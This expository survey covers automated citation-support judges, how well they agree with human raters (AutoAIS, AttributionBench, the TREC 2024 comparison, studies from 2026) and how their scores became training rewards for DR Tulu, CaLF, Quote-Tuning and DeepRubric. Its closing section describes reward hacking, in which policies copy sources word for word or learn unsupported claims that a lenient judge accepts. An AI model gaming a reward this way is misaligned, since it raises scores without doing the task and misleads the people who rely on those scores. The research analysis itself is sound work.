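Both kinds of judge were in use in 2025 and 2026. *DR Tulu* used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. *LAQuer* used the T5 classifier for its AutoAIS scores, on the grounds that earlier work had used it and that its scores correlate well with human AIS ratings. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) used an entailment model from the TRUE project to check whether documents written by a language model stayed faithful to an existing collection. These examples don't show which kind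 is more common. An older classifier has a practical advantage for research, since its parameters stay the same and new scores remain comparable with old ones.

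## How often automated judges agree with people

Researchers test an automated judge by having people judge the same answers and comparing the results. They can compare scores for whole systems or verdicts on single claims, and a judge can look much better on one comparison than on the other.

### Ranking systems and judging claims

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the claims that raters consider supported and 20% of those they consider unsupported, no matter which system wrote them. Four hypothetical systems would then score as follows.

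| System | Supported, according to raters | Supported, according to the judge | Claims on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 62% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 56% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| D | 40% | 44% | 80% |

Out of every 100 claims by system A, the judge accepts 56 of the 70 supported ones and 6 of the 30 unsupported ones, which makes 62. It puts all four systems in the right order even though it gets one claim in five wrong. More generally, if a judge accepts a share $t$ of supported claims and a share $f$ of unsupported ones, a system whose true share of supported claims is $p$ gets the score

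$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

This score increases linearly with $p$ whenever $t$ is larger than $f$. A judge with $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$ is right only 60% of the time, but it would still rank the systems correctly given enough claims to average out random error.

A training reward averages over far fewer verdicts, because each answer is scored only on its own few claims. If one answer makes a supported claim and another makes an unsupported one, the judge in the table scores the supported answer higher 64% of the time, the two equally 32% of the time and the unsupported one higher 4% of the time. As with a reward model, random errors like these do less harm than systematic ones.

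In the first large test of AutoAIS, Bohnet and colleagues had five raters judge each answer under the AIS rules, for 1,000 questions per system, and took the majority verdict. The correlation between the raters' scores and AutoAIS's was 0.96 across systems. It was much lower across single questions and varied from system to system, so they advised against reading much into the scores for individual questions.

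AutoAIS and human scores were also less closely related once AutoAIS influenced the answers. In one experiment, AutoAIS chose which of 50 retrieved passages the system would cite. This raised the share of the best system's answers that raters accepted from 65.5% to 71.4%. But raters scored systems that used AutoAIS this way lower than their AutoAIS scores would have predicted. Bohnet and colleagues explain that the passage with the highest AutoAIS score is not necessarily the one people prefer.

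Agreement on single claims can mislead too. If people accept 90% of claims, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side assigned labels at random but used each label as often as it actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between people and an automated judge that checked reports about news articles against a rubric, but a kappa of only 0.50. From these two figures, $p_e$ works out to about 73%.

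### Tests from 2023 and 2024

Gao, Yen and colleagues compared the ALCE benchmark's automatic scoring with human labels, which they treated as correct. The scoring matched 85.1% of the labels for citation recall and 77.6% of those for citation precision. Most of the difficulty was with irrelevant citations. The scoring found 75.6% of them, but people considered about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant to be useful, again because the classifier misses partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024), a method for scoring citations in the middle of a sentence, also agreed with people more on recall than on precision, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.62.

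In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models judge whether a source supports a statement. They wrote questions in 12 domains and put them to New Bing, Microsoft's search engine with written answers. They then labelled 242 pairs of statement and source by hand, according to whether the source supports the statement, contradicts it, or lacks the information to settle it. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 matched the human label for 85.1% of the pairs, compared with 55.0% for ChatGPT and 75.2% for the best of the smaller models the team had fine-tuned.

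Despite the 85.1% figure, GPT-4 was weak at identifying contradictions. Its F1 score for them was 45.0%, compared with 87.3% for supported statements. (F1 combines the share of such cases that a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right.) Models most often mistook contradictions for support, which would be a serious error in a training reward.

Yue and colleagues examined all of GPT-4's errors, about 36 in total. In 30.6% of them, GPT-4 overlooked a fine detail such as a date or number. In 22.2% it misunderstood the task or the labels, and in 13.9% it failed at a numerical or logical comparison. For example, one answer gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as \$131,930, while the source gave \$132,147. The researchers called this a contradiction, but GPT-4 accepted the answer because the figures were very close. In the remaining cases, it tended to miss clues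 in the context or judge without relying on the source, possibly using information from its training.

New Bing ran on GPT-4, so GPT-4 was judging answers it had helped to write. A model that misreads a page when answering might misread it in the same way when judging, and Yue and colleagues warn against too much optimism for this reason. GPT-4 did much worse on a second test, with 55.6% accuracy, but that score doesn't measure the bias, because the team made the second test by swapping answers or passages in existing question sets, and 16% of the 50 examples they checked had the wrong label.

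The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. On the New Bing answers, ChatGPT was 45.1% accurate with a prompt written for attribution and 61.7% accurate with one that asked about entailment.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) made it easier to compare the two kinds of judge. It combined seven sets of human judgments, including those from Attributed QA and from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines. It reduced all the labels to "attributable" or "not attributable", with equal numbers of each, and scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50%.

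| Judge, without further training | Attributed QA | Search engine audit | ExpertQA | Average of four related sets | Average of three other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier from the TRUE project | 85.2% | 68.5% | 54.5% | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 82.2% | 71.7% | 59.2% | 73.3% | 78.9% |

Neither judge was clearly better overall. The classifier did best on short answers with one Wikipedia paragraph each, the material Bohnet and colleagues had validated it on. It was barely better than guessing on ExpertQA, which contains the specialists' judgments from Malaviya and colleagues' study. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data helped most models, but the best result on ExpertQA was only 61.8%.

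The two judges also made different errors. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 26.3% of the ExpertQA examples and wrongly rejected 13.9%, while the classifier wrongly accepted 17.8% and wrongly rejected 27.3%. A reward based on the classifier would therefore deny credit to more good citations, while one based on GPT-4 would give credit to more bad ones. When Li, Yue and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be stricter, the change mainly replaced one kind of error with the other and improved accuracy only a little.

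Giving the GPT-3.5 judge the question or the full answer, along with the claim and evidence, didn't help either. Its average score stayed the same or fell. With the question included, it sometimes rejected supported claims because the evidence didn't directly answer the question.

### When the judge and the annotator saw different things

Li, Yue and colleagues then read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. They attributed 66% to missed details or faulty inferences, and 26.8% to differences between what the annotators and the model could see. In several of the original studies, annotators had read the whole web page and copied out the part they thought relevant, but the model received only that extract. Annotators had usually also read the earlier claims in the same answer. In such cases, the model may have disagreed with the annotators only because the extract was incomplete.

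One of their examples shows how hard it can be to decide who is right. An annotator accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002, but GPT-3.5 rejected it. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland would not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Li, Yue and colleagues counted this as a problem with the label because they thought the extract could not establish the claim, though the full page might. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the extract does support the claim, and the annotator seems to have been right.

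High agreement among annotators doesn't rule out this problem, because they may all have relied on the same missing text. The problem also affects judges trained on human labels. If the labels are based on the full page but the classifier sees only an extract, it will learn to accept some claims without enough evidence.

### The TREC comparison

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in a larger test. The answers came from 45 submissions on 36 topics at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups run their systems on shared questions. For each sentence, GPT-4o and the human judges read only the first cited passage, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and rated its support as full, partial or none.

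On 22 topics, human judges labeled 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of the pairs. Given how often each label was used, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the human judges. On the other 14 topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. The 72% figure is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is accurate, because the human judges may have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves.

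GPT-4o and the human judges agreed much more on the ranking of the submissions than on individual labels, where they agreed only 56% of the time when the humans labeled from scratch. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs they put in the same order, was above 0.79. If no submissions tie, GPT-4o and the human judges put at least 89% of the pairs in the same order.

Thakur and colleagues had another person judge, from scratch, 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge disagreed. For pairs that the NIST judges had labeled without seeing GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the NIST judge in 31%, and chose the third label in the rest. Disputed pairs made up 44% of the total, so if the sample is representative, GPT-4o would agree with this person about 9 percentage points more often than the NIST judges would across all pairs.

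GPT-4o looks at least as reliable as a trained NIST judge, but only when both are compared with one other person, the new judge. GPT-4o, the NIST judges and the new judge also seem to have used the labels differently. Among the disputed pairs, GPT-4o labeled about half as partial support, the NIST judges labeled 47% as no support, and the new judge labeled 50% as full support. Some disagreements may therefore have been about where partial support begins, which rereading the passage can't settle.

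Others were plain mistakes. In one case, the NIST judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both their ages as 19. Thakur and colleagues found that people sometimes missed a fact in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes accepted a claim that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they remembered it from elsewhere. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as police and security specialists, or rated a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

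A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs far more than either person did. On the pairs that NIST judges had labelled from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the NIST judges. Two language models may make the same mistakes, so developers should be careful about using one to confirm the other's verdicts.

### Judges tested in 2026

Five papers from 2026 test newer judges or use more specialized material. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* compares three recent models with two annotators, each of whom labelled about 100 claims. *Verified Misguidance* tests GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on five ways of classifying citations and answers, with 200 examples for each. In *LegalCiteTrust*, an expert checks a model's verdicts on citations in Chinese legal research reports. *Verifiable by Construction* uses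 70 clinical claims with verbatim quotes. *GANDR* tests an automated audit of legal answers on 131 claims that two annotators with legal training had labelled the same way.

| Test | Judge | Agreement between judge and people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Gemini-3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% to 90.2%, with the annotator they matched less well | 87.8% |
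| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o-mini | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 | At least 0.81 on a similar scale |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | A language model | Kappa 0.82 | One expert only |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91.4% and 88.6% | 91.4% |
| *GANDR* | Its own model-based audit | 45.8% (kappa 0.28) | 88.5% (kappa 0.85) |

The last column shows how much of the disagreement probably comes from the judge. In the clinical test, the judge agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, though with only 70 claims, each percentage has a margin of about six points. In *GANDR*, the two annotators agreed on most claims, so unclear labels can't explain the judge's low score. The judge had to choose among four labels, and it often agreed with the annotators that a claim lacked enough support but disagreed about the reason. The annotators agreed with the judge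 on only 15 of 35 claims it had called miscited. A reward that needs only a yes-or-no judgment might be less affected by this confusion.

Strong agreement between annotators may overstate how reliable their labels are. *GANDR*'s annotators were collaborators on the project, and the paper warns that they may have shared expectations. However, they labeled without seeing the judge's verdicts, unlike the annotators who produced the second set of TREC labels.

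Newer models don't explain all of the improvement since the TREC study. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4o, but its kappa in *Verified Misguidance* is more than twice the figure implied by the TREC labels. The tasks differed, and a judge's score on one kind of material is a poor predictor of its score on another.

Some newer judges are also stricter than people. In all 14 disagreements between DeepSeek V4 Flash and the two clinical annotators, the model rated the support lower. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator in the multimodal audit had accepted, apparently because it applied the category "overstated" more strictly to borderline cases.

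Automated judges can still be more lenient than people. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts check the citations in long reports on computer science questions. When the experts and the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, assessed the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on which citations were relevant. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. Many of the disagreements involved reports from one system, the research assistant Elicit, and leaving those reports out raised agreement to 75% and 81%. A judge's measured agreement with experts can therefore depend on which systems wrote the answers.

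Agreement may also depend on how well the experts know the topic. When experts chose questions close to their own field, they and the judge agreed on which of two reports supported more of its claims in 63.3% of 60 comparisons. When they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, agreement fell to 53.3% of 75 comparisons. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations about how a source should support a claim. With so few comparisons, however, the drop could be due to chance.

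### Matching judgments of support and matching preferences

A judge that recognizes support well may still be poor at predicting which answer people prefer. Hwang and colleagues tested this by asking experts to rank reports by preference, which gave 600 pairwise comparisons. With ties as a third possible verdict, two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. The judge's overall score, which also covered content and relevance, matched the experts' preferences almost as often, on 51.6% of pairs. Its citation recall score alone matched them on 41.9%, and its citation precision score alone on 42.3%. Six other runs, with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave similar results.

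The experts were choosing between whole reports, so these low figures aren't evidence that the judge assessed citations badly. When both experts preferred the same report, the two citation scores matched their choice between 58% and 59% of the time, so good citations were somewhat associated with preferred reports. Experts also varied widely in how much weight they gave citations.

Training on the right examples can matter more than a model's size for predicting preferences. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) presents a 220-million-parameter model that matched human preferences between long answers more often than GPT-4 did. Its developers trained it to score answers according to principles that they thought guide people's preferences. WebGPT's reward model was also meant to predict preferences, but its raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time.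 Predicting which answer people would find most useful is a different task from checking a citation, so doing well at one is not evidence that a judge can do the other.

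## How automated judgments become training rewards

Developers have trained models on automated verdicts in three main ways. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the same question, and a judge scores their citations 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The simplest method is to keep only the top-scoring answer and train the policy to imitate it. Another is to pair better answers with worse ones and train the policy to favour the better answer in each pair, so that it also learns from the worse ones. The third is to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the size of the differences between scores affects training as well as their order.

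### Keeping only well-supported answers

Aly, Tang and colleagues used the filtering method in research at Amazon, published as *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024). Their judge was a factual consistency model, which is closely related to an entailment classifier and estimates whether all the facts in a statement agree with a given text. They favoured AlignScore because it returns a number between 0 and 1, which lets a developer choose how strict to be.

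Their method, CaLF, starts from only four answers with correct citations. It also needs a stock of questions, retrieved passages for each question, and a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The model writes a varied set of answers. In the first round, it has the four examples in its prompt.
2. Software creates further candidates by replacing some of the citations with other retrieved passages.
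3. An answer survives only if its citation recall, its citation precision and its coverage of the expected facts all exceed a threshold.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the survivors and the four examples, and the new model writes the next set of answers.

The process ends when the share of surviving answers stops rising, or after a fixed number of rounds. Without the condition on expected facts, an answer that copied and cited an irrelevant passage would survive. The software adjusts the threshold to keep a minimum number of answers, so what counts as well supported depends partly on how good the candidates are.

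CaLF also uses the judge to decide which words matter. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of an answer has equal weight, so the model learns as much from "of" as from a name. Aly and colleagues instead minimized

$$-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t \log p(y_t \mid q, P, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $q$ the question and $P$ the passages. The weight $w_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much the token contributed to the judge's score. In a sentence about who played Galen in *Planet of the Apes*, the actor's name gets more weight than "of" or "was". Citation markers always get a weight of 1, because the judge doesn't see them.

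On the ALCE benchmark, CaLF raised citation F1 (a combination of recall and precision) by an average of 34.1 points over prompting the same models with examples, and by 15.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The trained models also beat ChatGPT by an average of 10.5 points. These scores came from ALCE's T5 entailment classifier. Scoring with a different model from the one that selected the training data is a useful precaution, but the two may share weaknesses. Aly and colleagues also report that human evaluators preferred CaLF's answers to those of the ordinary fine-tuned model, so the evidence of improvement does not come only from classifiers.

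### Ranking answers by how much they quote

*Verifiable by Design* (2024) presents Quote-Tuning, which turns automated scores into preference pairs. The researchers sampled several responses from a language model, and software ranked them by how much text they quoted word for word from a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. The model then trained on pairs in which the response that quoted more was preferred.

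Direct preference optimization, a common way of training on pairs, needs no separate reward model. It takes the usual formula for a comparison and replaces the reward model's scores with the policy's own probabilities:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is again the policy, $\pi_0$ is its starting point, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards that starting point. Training fits $\pi$ directly to the recorded preferences. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a policy that is ten times as likely to write $a$ as it was at the start, and a tenth as likely to write $b$, gives the preference for $a$ a probability of about 61%, so training would push the policy further in that direction.

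Quote-Tuning measures copying rather than support, because the software never compares a claim with evidence. The model also quotes from what it memorized during its original training, not from a retrieved page. A verbatim quote is easier to trace than other answers from memory, since the reader can search for the words. *Verifiable by Design* reports that the method, without human annotation, makes responses easier to verify. But a response full of irrelevant quotations could rank above a short correct answer in the model's own words, and the method would reward quoting the Red Bull slogan as much as any other sentence on Wikipedia.

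### Rewarding sentences and citations directly

Huang and colleagues used direct rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on questions from the ALCE benchmark, with separate rewards for correct content, citation recall and citation precision. The rewards are "fine-grained" because they attach to particular sentences and citations. If an answer about a bridge cites good evidence for its opening date and none for its tolls, scoring each sentence locates the problem, while a single score for the whole answer would show only that something was wrong. The trained model did better than the much larger GPT-3.5-turbo on the benchmark.

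### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao and colleagues first released DR Tulu, their model for long research answers, in November 2025. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it on about 16,000 examples of searching and citing, most written by GPT-5. They then used about 9,000 questions for reinforcement learning. Some of these questions came from Search Arena, the website where the public votes on cited answers, but the developers did not use the votes.

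For each question, the policy ran its own searches and wrote eight answers. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ become less likely. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 give $A_i$ values of about 1.24, 0.58, −0.41 and −1.40. If all the answers to a question get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question.

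DR Tulu marks the exact words that a citation is meant to support and gives the cited snippet's identifier. To compute the citation reward, software first divides the answer into claims, each with the identifiers it cites, if any. The citation-format score $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of the answer's distinct identifiers that belong to snippets the searches returned, or 0 if the answer cites nothing. This score penalizes invented sources but doesn't measure whether a source supports the claim.

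GPT-4.1-mini then judges each claim $c$. If the claim has citations, the judge reads their snippets joined together and grades the support $r(c)$ as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). If it has none, the judge decides whether it needs one, and

$$r(c) = 1 - \text{NeedCite}(c),$$

where NeedCite is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge also marks the joined snippets as relevant to the claim, $p(c) = 1$, or irrelevant, $p(c) = 0$. Claims without citations automatically get $p(c) = 1$. Support and relevance combine into a score for the claim, which is 0 if both are 0:

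$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)}.$$

With $\overline{F_1}$ for the average of $f(c)$ over all claims, the citation reward is

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

In the earlier answer about the bridge, passage A supports the first two statements, passage B is about the city's trams in general, and passage C says only that the city borrowed money to build the bridge.

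| Statement | Cites | Support $r$ | Relevance $p$ | Score $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in May 1932. | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trams crossed the bridge until 1961. | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tolls repaid the cost of the bridge. | C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The bridge is the city's busiest crossing. | Nothing | 0 if it needs a citation, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

Under ALCE's rules, this answer had a citation recall of 0.5. Here, recall stays at 0.5 if the judge decides that the uncited last statement needs a citation, but rises to 0.75 if not. All three identifiers are real, so the format score is 1. The citation reward is therefore 0.70 if the judge decides that the statement needs a citation and 0.85 if not.

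The useless citation to passage B does not lower the reward. ALCE's formula marked B as irrelevant, but DR Tulu's judge evaluates A and B as one text and finds relevant material in A. The relevance check rarely affects the reward. If the evidence gives no support, $f$ is 0 whether or not the evidence is relevant. If it gives some support, a consistent judge will also rate it relevant. The check changes the score only when the judge's two verdicts conflict, reducing it to 0. The formula also gives partial support a score above its grade of 0.5, since $r = 0.5$ and $p = 1$ give $f = 0.67$.

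### The rubric beside it

DR Tulu uses its citation reward alongside a rubric reward, which scores the answer on a weighted list of criteria, and two smaller rewards. One is for putting the answer, citations and searches in the expected format. The other is for searching, and reaches its maximum at three searches.

Before training, a language model searches for documents about each question and uses them to write an initial list of criteria. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest answers and adds criteria for good points that the list doesn't cover or for new kinds of bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to raise citation precision. Software then removes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps at most the five that best distinguish the answers. Shao and colleagues found that training without these updates lowered average performance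 by up to two points.

A separate test replaced both GPT judges with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average score over four benchmarks was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT judges and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Training with a much weaker judge therefore produced most of the improvement seen with the GPT judges. These scores measure overall quality, so they don't show that the weaker judge was equally good at checking citations.

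Training required far more judgments than paid raters could make. Each step produced eight answers to each of 32 questions, so the full run of 4,000 steps produced about a million answers. The citation reward was on for 1,300 of those steps, or about 333,000 answers. Assuming 30 claims per answer, the judge assessed about 10 million claims. At one minute per claim, people would need more than 160,000 hours to do the same work.

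### Did the citation reward improve the citations?

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall on the same test, although it cites whole web pages, while DR Tulu cites short snippets that are easier to check. The benchmark's judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, was different from the one used in DR Tulu's training, but Hwang and colleagues had found it more lenient than experts.

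The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. Shao and colleagues continued training the step-650 model both with and without the citation reward. At step 1,300, the average score over the four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the scientific benchmark, the scores were 86.4 and 86.7, respectively. That benchmark's score averages four measures, including citation precision and citation recall. A five-point drop in both would have lowered the score by 2.5 points unless the other two measures had improved to compensate, so the two versions probably cited about equally well.

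This experiment shows that the citation reward added little between steps 650 and 1,300. It can't show what the reward did before then, because both versions had already trained with it for 650 steps. Testing the reward's full effect would require a run without it from the start, and the team reports no such run.

The main run offers some further evidence. Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after step 650, because it seemed to have stopped helping and the many calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to the end because citation performance had dropped. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, list scores for two checkpoints from the period when it was off:

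| DR Tulu's training | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| Step 1,000 | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Step 1,900 | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Step 4,000, after the reward's return | 90.5% | 71.6% |

Nearly all the improvement had happened by step 1,000. Both scores then fell slightly while the reward was off, and only precision had recovered by the end. Changes of two points on a benchmark of 100 questions could be due to chance. Still, these scores and the team's decision to restore the reward suggest that citation quality can decline when it is not directly rewarded. The rubric reward, which was on throughout, may also have contributed to the initial improvement.

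### DeepRubric's version

Zhu and colleagues trained DeepRubric-8B from the same starting model and adapted DR Tulu's citation reward. They kept the weights of 0.6 for the average F1 and 0.4 for format but changed what the format score measures. With $v$ for the share of cited identifiers that are real, and $m$ for the share of cited claims that are more than a few words long, the new score is

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n).$$

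Here $d$ measures how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and $n$ is the number of distinct real sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1. The answer about the bridge has three sources, so $n = 0.5$. With perfect spread, its format score is 0.9, and its citation reward is 0.66 or 0.81, depending on the uncited statement. Three more real sources would bring the format score to 1 even if they supported none of its statements. Voters on Search Arena also tended to choose answers with more citations, but here the developers wrote that preference into the formula.

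The judge's instructions contain similar decisions. A claim counts as fully supported if the snippet backs most of its information, and as partially supported if the snippet backs more than half, even if the rest is missing from the snippet or contradicts it. A claim that correctly gives a bridge's opening month, architect and length but gets the year wrong could therefore count as partially supported and score 0.67, whereas it would fail under the Attributable to Identified Sources rule.

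The instructions also require citations for concrete facts, numbers and comparisons, but not for transitions, restatements of the question or summaries of cited claims. "The bridge is the city's busiest crossing" is a comparison, so without a citation it should score 0. Unlike WebGPT's raters, this judge has no exemption for common knowledge.

The full training reward gives the rubric a weight of 0.5, the citation reward 0.2, general formatting 0.2 and searching 0.1. Average F1 makes up 0.6 of the citation reward, so going from no supported claims to perfect support adds only 0.12 to a total reward out of 1. Support can still have a large influence because GRPO uses the differences in reward within a group. If the eight answers have similar rubric scores, differences in their citations can determine which ones become more likely.

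DeepRubric differs from DR Tulu mainly in how it builds the rubric. DR Tulu starts from a question and searches for material to write criteria from, while DeepRubric starts from documents in Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. A language model breaks a topic into smaller and smaller questions that the documents can answer, then writes a research question and a set of criteria from the results. Each factual criterion comes with its supporting documents, which the judge can consult when it scores an answer. These documents may differ from the ones the answer cites.

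To test these rubrics, Zhu and colleagues had software replace three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The document-based rubrics scored the original above the altered version in 93.9% of cases, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written from the question and a search.

On the same scientific benchmark as DR Tulu, DeepRubric-8B's citation precision rose from 83.9% before reinforcement learning to 91.5% after it, and its recall rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. Training took 140 steps and about 750 GPU hours, whereas DR Tulu's first 1,900 steps took about 9,700 GPU hours. The two models' citation scores are too close to show that either reward is better. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s ablations vary how the rubrics are made but keep the citation reward in place, so they don't measure how much that reward contributed.

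### Learning from citations that authors chose

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find the paper that a passage cites, and rewards it without using a judge to assess support. The passages come from published computer science papers, with the citation hidden in each. The model can search an index of scientific literature, read what it finds and select one paper, in at most five actions. Its reward is 1 if it selects the paper that the author cited and 0 otherwise. Software checks this by comparing the papers' identifiers or, if those don't match, their titles.

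The standard consists of citations that authors had already chosen while writing their papers, so nobody had to hire raters. Those authors usually knew more about the subject than a rater would. The model can't invent a reference because it must select a paper that its searches returned.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on only 350 passages, with eight attempts at each, and tested it on 299 passages from later papers. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7% and Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model from Google, scored 72.0%. Accuracy is the product of how often the right paper appears in the search results and how often the model then selects it. Training raised the search rate from 58.6% to 68.1% and the selection rate from 84.2% to 87.7%, so most of the improvement came from better searching. For a passage about how models refuse harmful requests, the untrained model ended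 up searching for the psychology of decision-making. The trained model kept the passage's distinctive words in its search and found the paper at once.

A more detailed reward didn't help. When Choi and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for any search that turned up the right paper, accuracy after training on the 350 passages was only 52.0%. With 1,000 passages, the two rewards gave similar results, 58.3% with the bonus and 59.0% without. They tried only one bonus size, so the results don't show whether rewarding intermediate steps can work.

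An author's citation isn't always evidence for the sentence it appears in. Choi and colleagues examined 100 of the citations by hand and found that 68 directly supported the claim and five partly supported it. Another 20 gave background, six were only related to the subject, and one was unclear. In 15 of the 100 passages, the author could plausibly have cited another paper instead. A model gets no reward for selecting a good alternative, but gets full reward for recovering a background reference that supports no particular claim. The researchers treat their task as a first stage and leave checking support to a later one.

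### Where people still decide

People remain involved in all of these methods, although mostly before the policy writes its answers or after training has finished.

| Method | Source of the verdict | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| CaLF | Factual consistency model | The labels that trained the judge, the four cited examples, the expected facts, and an evaluation after training |
| Quote-Tuning | Word-for-word match with trusted text | The choice of which text to trust, and the work of its writers and editors |
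| Fine-grained rewards | Automated scores for content and citations | The labels behind the automated judge and the benchmark's reference answers |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1-mini with written instructions | The public's questions, the instructions, the weights in the reward, and test criteria that people wrote or checked |
| DeepRubric | Qwen3.5-35B with written instructions | The source documents, the instructions, the weights, and similar test criteria |
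| ATTRICITE | Match with the published citation | The authors' choices and the team's manual checks of the data |

GopherCite's developers had people rate the policy's new answers between rounds of training, but none of these six methods does. DR Tulu comes closest with its changing rubrics, though it uses GPT-4.1 instead of people to evaluate the new answers and update the reward criteria.

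## What the change of judge lost and gained

Suppose that an automated judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. An answer in which 60% of the claims have support then has an expected score of

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.62,$$

while an answer with 80% support can expect 0.76. The judge makes many mistakes, but the better-supported answer still wins on average. Now suppose that the policy learns to write a kind of unsupported claim that this judge accepts 80% of the time. If all the unsupported claims in the first answer are of this kind, its expected score becomes

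$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.86,$$

and it beats the better answer. Any acceptance rate above 55% would be enough for it to win. A perfectly supported answer would expect only 0.90, so the policy also has little left to gain from finding better evidence.

Testing the judge before training would probably not reveal this weakness. If only one in fifty unsupported claims in the test is of the kind the judge accepts 80% of the time, these claims add 1.6 percentage points to its 20% error rate. Training can then make them common, because each one the judge accepts raises the reward of the answer that contains it.

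### Scoring well without better evidence

Copying the source is the best-documented way to raise a support score. In 2023, the ALCE benchmark's developers showed that a copied search result gets nearly full marks for its citations. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that policies trained to agree with their sources exploit the reward by copying them. It also cites earlier work in which an entailment reward could make summaries more consistent with the source but less informative. Shao and colleagues, who trained DR Tulu, give word-for-word copying as an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended task better.

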